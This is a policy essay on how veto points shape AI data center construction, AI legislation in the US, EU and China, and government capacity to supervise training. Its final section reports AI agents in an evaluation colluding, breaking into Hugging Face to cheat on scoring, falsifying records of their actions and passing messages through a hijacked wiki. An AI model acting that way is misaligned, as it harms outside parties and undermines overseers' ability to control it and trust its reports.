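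China is the clearest example of a country that is short of computing power even though people there have little power to block data centers. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, has one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Energy is abundant there, and satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for data centers (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). Yet in November 2026 the site had only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

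*Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and can supply its computers with 170 megawatts. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running about 20 months later, in June 2025. Each later building has taken about two years from the start of work on its outer shell. These times are similar to American ones, though the Abilene site was built faster.

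Horinger mostly lacks good chips. American export controls keep the best ones out of China and restrict the equipment for making them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far behind Colossus 2. The ability to clear villages has not made up for the chip shortage. But one campus cannot show how fast China would build with plenty of chips, because Huawei has little reason to hurry a building it can't fill.

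China's shortage is partly the result of a veto held by the United States government. An export control applies to every site in China, so Huawei can't escape it by moving to another province.

Vetoes and shortages are also hard to separate in the United States. New power lines involve several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. The country built an average of 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016. A data center may therefore lack power because someone blocked a power line years earlier.

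Some of the shortage comes from rules that nobody uses to block projects. Most American grids make a new power plant wait until they have upgraded every line it might overload. Texas lets plants connect first and tells them to cut output when lines are full. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Texas connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere. They also cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers reduced their demand 1 percent of the time. Grid operators could gain a lot of that capacity without taking away any town's right to refuse a project.

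### Slower, elsewhere or on better terms

Local vetoes have not visibly slowed AI as a whole. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

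With growth that fast, even a large obstacle causes a short delay. If opponents permanently prevent a share x of the world's capacity, and capacity grows by a factor g each year, the world reaches any given total late by

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − x)) ÷ ln(g)

With g at 3.3, preventing a tenth of all capacity would delay the total by about a month. To delay it by a year, opponents would have to prevent 70 percent. These rough estimates assume that growth continues at the same rate. If opposition spread enough to lower the growth rate, the delay would get longer every year. Chip sales also include chips that nobody has plugged in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem is power, not a glut of computing capacity.

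Opposition is more likely to move data centers than to stop them. Some will go to rural counties with fewer lawyers and planners, much as Xiamen's chemical plant went to a poorer area down the coast. Others may leave the country. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most attractive of the ten countries, but adding a year to American timelines drops it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

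Electricity supply and war limit how much could move. All the Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026. If the war there delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the model would rank the Emirates sixth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host most of the world's AI computing, partly because a government can more easily inspect and regulate a data center on its own soil. On that view, a veto that sends a project abroad weakens the country's power to govern AI.

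The strongest case for local vetoes is that they win better terms. A company that would lose $178 million from a three-month delay can afford to pay for a town's water system. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a federal pledge that their data centers would not raise household electricity costs. At least 18 states had created special rates for large power users by then or soon after. Opposition probably helped bring this about, though utilities and state regulators had their own reasons to worry about costs.

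To bargain well, a town has to know what a project will cost it and be able to approve a good offer promptly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer fast reviews to projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades, since developers value speed more than most subsidies. A government can only make this trade if it has enough staff to review projects quickly. A short moratorium can give a small town time to hire advisers and write standards, but the developer may find another town during a long one.

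Opponents doubt that developers will keep their side of such bargains. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide by a network of local elected officials, says the industry's strategy is to win approval before communities can assess the risks. It accuses companies of straining water and power supplies and draining public budgets through tax breaks, and says the promised economic benefits "rarely materialize". The environmental law group Earthjustice, in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, says a quarter of New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills. For these critics, refusing a project can be a good result in itself.

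Developers and construction unions expect restrictions on data centers to reduce investment and jobs. New York's Business Council called the mandates in the state's bill "expansive and unworkable", according to News From The States. Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's pipe trades association, objected only to the bill's freeze, because his members had trained for years to build such sites. "We want these jobs," he said. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, replied that data centers create few jobs for the money they take to build and run. A Brookings report partly supports her. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, it found that data centers create some local jobs, but fewer than many proponents claim, and that at some sites the jobs are mostly temporary. Their being temporary is not much of an objection for Nadeau's members,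 who do temporary construction work for a living.

People who want AI itself slowed have a different reason to block data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting new construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a policy guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, presents their proposal as a strong example to follow. In Tsebelis's terms, a moratorium would replace the default solution, in which companies keep building while Congress is deadlocked, with one that the industry likes much less. Companies would then have good reason to accept rules they now resist. But Congress would first have to pass the moratorium, through the same veto points that have held up an AI law.

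Phillips-Robins and colleagues object that a halt would give up the benefits of AI and leave its development to authoritarian competitors. Horinger suggests that the second danger is smaller in the short run than they imply, since China's shortage of chips would outlast a one-year American pause. A halt to construction would also leave every existing data center running, so Google, OpenAI and the other companies that already have the most computing power could keep training new models, with less competition from rivals that had not yet built data centers.

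## Making law for AI

A company that already has a data center can train a new model there without asking any public body. A government that wants to set conditions on the training usually has to pass a law first. Many people who worry about AI therefore think that veto points hold back its governance more than they hold back the technology. Their reasoning, which can be called the asymmetry argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

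1. A company needs few or no public consents to train and release a model.
2. A government needs many consents to pass a new law.
3. AI's capabilities change faster than the law does.
4. So veto points slow the governance of AI more than its development.

The first premise is nearly true in the United States, where Congress has never required a license to train or release a model. It is less true in China, where the provider of a chatbot that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before releasing it to the public. The second premise fits Congress well. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Companies can then challenge the law in court.

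Even if all three premises are true, vetoes may not be the main reason that AI law is slow. Legislators may not know what to require, or may not want to require anything. If so, governments with fewer veto players would be slow too.

### Why blocking a law doesn't keep things as they are

The political scientist Jacob Hacker described policy drift in 2004, in a study of American social programs. Congress had seldom cut these programs, yet they protected people less and less, because work and family life had changed and the programs hadn't. The federal minimum wage is an example. Congress last raised it in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and inflation has since reduced what it buys by roughly a third. Opponents of a minimum wage could reduce its value without passing a cut, by blocking votes to raise it.

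Drift happens when a law is hard to amend and officials have little freedom to reinterpret it. If officials do have that freedom, they can use an old law for new purposes, which Hacker calls conversion. Legislators who can easily pass new rules but not remove old ones tend to layer the new rules on top of the old.

AI laws are especially prone to drift when they define a dangerous model by the amount of computation that went into training it. California's laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, which is roughly what Epoch AI has estimated for language models. A model as capable as the ones legislators had in mind would then need, after t years,

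operations = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

That is a ninth of the threshold after two years and about 1 percent of it after four. By then, developers could build such a model without coming under the law.

Drift can also broaden a law. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Only one or two models had used that much when negotiators chose the figure in December 2023, but Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025. The European Commission can adjust the threshold itself unless Parliament or the member states object. In California, an agency can recommend changes to the state's definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

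### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A fixed size threshold does become outdated as smaller models grow more capable, but the bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

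Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. That December Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
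| **Main duty** | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
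| **In force** | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The veto of SB 1047 changed the law's content more than it delayed the law. The bill would have let the state judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that plan, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. Tsebelis's model predicts this result when one player can block any change he does not prefer to the status quo.

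California still needed only about 20 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to a signed law, which is less than the time it takes to bring an American data center into service. A state has far fewer hurdles than Congress, and fifty of them can try. If each had only a 3 percent chance of passing an AI safety law in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be

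1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

One state's law can affect the whole industry. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American AI regulation, notes that rules in states such as California and New York can influence technology companies well beyond state borders, because the companies have important ties there. State lawmaking is therefore a form of parallel approval, and it has a weakness like the unilateralist's curse, since the most worried state may set the rule for everyone.

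### When vetoes protect regulation

Companies and the Trump administration want to replace these state laws with a single national standard, or to remove them without a replacement. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, moved to take the ban out. The Senate agreed on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

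The margin overstates opposition to the ban. A compromise that would have shortened it had just collapsed, and the ban's leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted with the majority once he had lost. Still, the Senate blocked a deregulatory measure that the House had approved. Republicans tried again that November, hoping to attach preemption, the overriding of state law, to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passed the bill without it.

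President Trump then acted alone in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered burdensome. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is mostly right about the president, who can't cancel a state law by signing an order. But an agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power, and a court can strike a state law down.

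The most serious attempt at a bargain came on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. The 269-page draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

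Tsebelis's model helps explain why such bargains are hard. For example, a bill might need the consent of two senators whose preferred strictness for AI rules is 1 and 7 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Senator at 1 accepts | Senator at 7 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No state laws (status quo at 0)** | 0 to 2 | Anything | 0 to 2 |
| **State laws in force (status quo at 4)** | 0 to 4 | 4 to 10 | No change |
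| **The same, if the senator at 1 values one national rule as much as 2 points** | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 |

Before any state acted, the two could have agreed on a weak national law. Once California and New York had legislated, the senator at 7 would no longer accept one, because it would displace stricter state laws. Preemption can then pass only if its supporters want a single national rule enough to accept stricter requirements in exchange. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan tested whether they did, and whether the other side would believe its terms were strict enough. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law.

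### The European Union's timetable

No single national government could veto the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposes laws of this kind, and they pass if Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both agree. In the Council, 15 of the 27 states can approve a law if they have 65 percent of the EU's population. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose models. They won softer terms, but the final Act still included binding rules for these models.

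The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **April 2021** | The Commission proposes the law |
| **December 2023** | Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| **July 2024** | The EU publishes the final text |
| **February 2025** | Bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| **August 2025** | Duties for general-purpose models begin, without fines |
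| **August 2026** | Most other rules take effect and enforcement starts |
| **December 2027** | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| **August 2028** | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The EU needed 39 months to get the AI Act from proposal to published law, and will need more than seven years to apply all of it. Vetoes explain little of the delay in applying it. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a voluntary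 code of practice instead. The standards bodies work by consensus, so some of the delay may come from members blocking agreement, but it looks mostly like a shortage of capacity, which more votes in Parliament wouldn't have fixed.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. The Council approved it on June 29, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The process took a little over seven months.

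The amendment passed quickly even though hardly anyone was happy with it. Several groups on the right and in the center wanted deeper cuts. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the law and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They did welcome a new ban on apps that make fake nude pictures. But if negotiators had failed to agree by August 2, the high-risk rules would have taken effect without the standards companies needed in order to comply. Most players disliked that default, which made agreement easier, as in Tsebelis's example of an expiring law.

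The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the act requires too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. She is right that postponing a rule doesn't improve it. The extra time is useful if the standards bodies finish their work, but their record so far isn't encouraging.

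### China's quick measures and slow law

China regulates AI mainly through measures that government agencies issue without a vote in the legislature. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) recounts how the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, started with specific uses of AI, such as recommendation systems and synthetic media. The regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Seven agencies jointly issued the final version in July, and it took effect on August 15. At that point the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which it had proposed in April 2021.

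Chinese agencies listened to objections even though nobody could veto their rules. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were truthful, while the final version calls for effective steps to improve the data. The final version also leaves out systems that companies don't offer to the public in China, so it does little about risks that arise inside a laboratory before release. *Regulatory Markets* adds that a national standards organization turned the rules into specific tests. It also notes that private companies must have an internal Communist Party organization, which gives the state a direct view of their work that American agencies lack.

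A general AI law has been much slower. China's cabinet put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 the national planning agency promised to speed up the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On November 3 it promised again, this time to accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" law along with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

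China has few veto points but still has not passed an AI law, so veto points are probably not the main cause of slow AI legislation. China's leaders may feel little need for a law because agencies can already add rules whenever a new product worries them. Disagreement about who should be in charge may also have slowed legislation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares two draft laws by Chinese experts. One would create a national AI administration under a party committee, and the other would rely on existing institutions. Ministries that might lose authority to a new agency have reason to prefer the second.

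Local governments in China also make AI law. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted regulations to promote their AI industries in 2022, before the central government had rules for generative AI. In *Techno-Federalism*, Jason Jia-Xi Wu (2025) argues that the United States and China are partly converging on fragmented governance. American states lead while the federal government plays a smaller role, and Chinese local governments carry out and experiment with national policy. Wu attributes this to technology companies, which increasingly act as regulators themselves and exploit differences between jurisdictions. This explanation only partly fits the American fight over preemption, in which the companies are trying to eliminate those differences.

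### Governments use the tools they can

In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman explain a similar pattern in the competition over advanced chips. The United States, China and the EU all want secure supplies, and all use subsidies, export controls and limits on investment, but each relies most on the tools that its own institutions make easy to use.

In the United States, Congress long ago gave the president broad powers over exports and over economic transactions during a declared emergency, so the Biden administration could impose sweeping chip controls on China in October 2022 without a new vote in Congress. But subsidies need money from Congress, and disputes over unrelated spending almost blocked the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for chip factories. Members who supported the act then tried to steer the money to their districts,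 as Cox and McCubbins would expect.

The EU has the opposite profile. It has strong powers over its internal market, but national security belongs to the member states and its own budget is small. Only €3.3 billion of the €43 billion in its Chips Act comes from the EU itself. China's government can direct money and companies more freely than either, but no formal check forces it to correct a mistake. Bradford and colleagues also think the government's desire for control discourages innovation. DeepSeek, one of the country's most successful AI companies, grew out of a hedge fund and wasn't part of any government plan.

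Bradford and colleagues studied chips and only suggest that the lessons extend to AI, but they extend fairly well. They explain why the EU has a general AI law and few AI data centers, and they show that the American problem is narrower than general gridlock. Congress passed a law that lets the president stop a chip from leaving the country, but no comparable statute lets him stop a company from releasing a dangerous model at home. One law delegating that power would spare later presidents from going back to Congress each time the technology changed.

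The bureau that runs US export controls has very broad legal authority but, according to Bradford and colleagues, lacks the resources for its new role. They expect the United States to keep its controls for a long time but enforce them imperfectly.

### Substitutes for a statute

When Congress doesn't pass a law, others still try to govern AI with whatever they control. The results differ mainly in how long they last.

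| Form | Who has to agree | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal statute** | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | A new statute or a court ruling |
| **Executive order** | The president | Any later president's signature, or a court ruling |
| **State law** | A state's legislature and governor | Repeal, federal preemption or a court ruling |
| **Voluntary commitment** | The company | The company changes its mind |
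| **Lawsuit** | A judge, and often a jury | An appeal or a settlement |

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI was the most ambitious of these substitutes. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) counts more than 100 tasks in the order for over 50 federal bodies. The order worked largely through existing laws and agencies, and it also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

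An executive order can also set policy until Congress legislates. Lawmakers couldn't agree on how to limit American investment in Chinese technology, so Biden restricted it by order in August 2023. Congress wrote such limits into the defense bill of December 2025, the same bill that left out preemption.

Voluntary commitments are the easiest to obtain. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release. No official could punish a company for breaking that promise. Even a weak statute can make voluntary promises much stronger. California's SB 53, for example, gives the state some power to punish companies, because a company that publishes a safety plan must follow it.

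State laws are easy to pass but surprisingly durable, because the same veto points that prevent Congress from regulating AI also prevent it from overriding the states. Making federal lawmaking easier, for example by ending the Senate's 60-vote rule, could also let a narrow majority override SB 53.

### Laws already on the books

A common reply to the asymmetry argument is that AI was never unregulated. In April 2023 four federal agencies said jointly that their existing powers over fraud, discrimination and unfair competition apply to automated systems. States have similar tools. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* notes that every state has a consumer protection statute resembling the one federal regulators use, and that product liability law could also suit some AI systems if courts develop it that way.

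In May 2025, a federal judge allowed a Florida mother's product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. She had sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The parties agreed to settle the following January, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. State prosecutors can also use old laws against new conduct, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by the company's AI agents.

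This reply is correct but limited, and it weakens the second premise. Applying an old law to a new purpose doesn't require a vote in Congress. But it has become harder for federal agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Existing law also applies mainly after someone has been harmed. It can make a company pay for a death, but it usually can't make the company test a model first or report the results to the government. If an AI system caused a disaster that cost more than its developer was worth, a lawsuit couldn't fully compensate the victims.

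### The value of slow lawmaking

Another reply is that slow lawmaking prevents bad early rules, and the EU offers the best example. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one after ChatGPT's release made the need clear. A law passed within a year would have left out the technology that now matters most. California's veto may have helped in a smaller way by giving Newsom's advisers a year to study the subject, but the state lost the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

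Delay helped in these cases because somebody used the time to learn and then acted on what they learned. Members of Congress have also learned something from the hearings on AI held since 2023, but they haven't turned it into a law. Waiting also doesn't keep a bad early rule from applying if existing laws are changing in meaning, because a legislature that does nothing for three years has in effect chosen whatever those laws have come to mean.

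Legislators can lower the risk of a bad rule without delaying it, by letting an agency update it or by giving it an expiry date. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would end its preemption of state law after three years unless Congress acted, so companies that wanted to keep a national standard would have to bargain for it again. But three years is a long time in AI. Senators first questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, only about three years before the draft appeared.

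## Supervising and halting AI development

A law against dangerous training would do little unless officials could tell when a company was breaking it. A company that wants to build a data center has to apply to the county board, which can block the project by majority vote. But to stop a company from training a model in a data center it already has, officials must find out what it is doing, show that this breaks a rule, order a halt, and keep checking that the company has obeyed. Hundreds of American local governments have paused or banned data centers, but very few American officials could take any of the steps needed to halt training.

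### What it takes to stop a training run

To supervise or halt a training run, a government first has to know that it exists. According to European Commission guidance, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The Biden administration proposed a similar US rule, which would have covered safety tests and protection against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

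Officials also need tests that show what a model can do, and staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. They need legal authority to demand access and to order a halt. Finally, they need a penalty that makes obeying worthwhile. A company that cares only about money will obey if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from disobeying

Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $180 million, roughly the Carnegie Endowment model's estimate for a three-month delay to a 100-megawatt data center. If the government has a one in ten chance of detecting that the developer kept training, the penalty has to exceed $1.8 billion to deter it from continuing to train. If the chance is nine in ten, a penalty of about $200 million is enough, so better inspection can substitute for larger fines. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small in both cases. The EU can fine developers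 up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so a $200 million fine requires a turnover of about $6.7 billion, and a $1.8 billion fine requires $60 billion. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, so the fines needed are probably lower.

### Three agencies

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to make developers cooperate. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in early 2025 that the institute seemed to have more than 150 staff, about five times as many as the EU then had working on its AI Act. The institute's large budget lets it hire researchers from the leading AI companies, and British governments have made such hiring a formal target.

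The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its work as developing voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 the center agreed with three companies to test models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The following month, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and specified that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

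The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the figure is closer to $100 million (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He wrote a bill to give the center a basis in law, which a House committee approved in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later the center's director resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the center still had no permanent head, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

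The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they escalate. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer offers a remedy during this process, the Commission may make the offer legally binding.

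The European Commission's AI Office has a small staff for this job. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each model over the EU's computing threshold, by a mid-2025 count. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure for the safety unit, taken from a Commission reply to Parliament. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* forecasts about 40 more posts in 2027 across the office's two enforcement units. Besides money, Winter and Bullock blame slow hiring and political pressure to balance the nationalities of EU officials.

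| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Over 150 in early 2025 | Very few, with no permanent head | Over 140, of whom 71 work in the two enforcement units |
| **Budget** | Roughly ten times the American center's | About $15 million in fiscal year 2026 | Part of a larger Commission department |
| **Access to models** | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | The office can demand it |
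| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | It can order a model off the European market |

The country where most frontier developers work thus has the weakest of the three agencies. But the EU's powers reach American companies that sell in Europe, and its AI Office has started to use them. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. This is a sensible way for a small staff to learn, but critics in Brussels already complain about the pace, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

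### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity evaluation in which tens of thousands of AI agents, working separately, tried to break into practice targets. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into in the way the rules required. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored so that the agents could cheat.

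Hugging Face was the first to discover that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools and notified law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

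The best public account of what the agents did comes from three private researchers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them question its staff, and they describe its researchers as forthcoming. But OpenAI also set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders got, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The three could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents.

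This investigation was much better than none, but OpenAI could have refused it. A government supervisor would want answers to the questions it left out. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behavior.

The investigation also shows how hard the technical work is. The agents learned to falsify some records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze it. The model made errors that they caught only later. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided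 free. Buying that much for a single case would take nearly 3 percent of the American center's yearly funding.

### What public bodies could compel

American prosecutors could have sought warrants or subpoenas in a criminal inquiry, but the purpose of such an inquiry is to determine whether someone committed a crime, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has. CAISSI could not compel anyone to cooperate. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony after a plane crash even if nobody suspects a crime.

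California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Lawmakers had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, so lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified. It also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This requirement could matter more than the rules on publication, because the main model in this case was never for sale.

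The EU's enforcement powers took effect about three weeks after the attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". It is disputed whether the companies had told the Commission earlier. The act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, so it may not cover an internal research model.

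A second case showed the same weakness. For two months, OpenAI agents used an abandoned German wiki to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The industry code that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but nobody has shown that the wiki episode did measurable harm. A duty to report also achieves little if the company hasn't noticed the problem.

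These cases show a gap in laws that apply when a company releases a model. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about release. A rule requiring approval before release would have applied too late to stop the attack, and might have encouraged the company to run more such tests. Supervisors who want to prevent similar incidents need to know how companies contain models before releasing them.

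State attorneys general were the first to increase the pressure. A group of them demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16. He accuses it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about endangering the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

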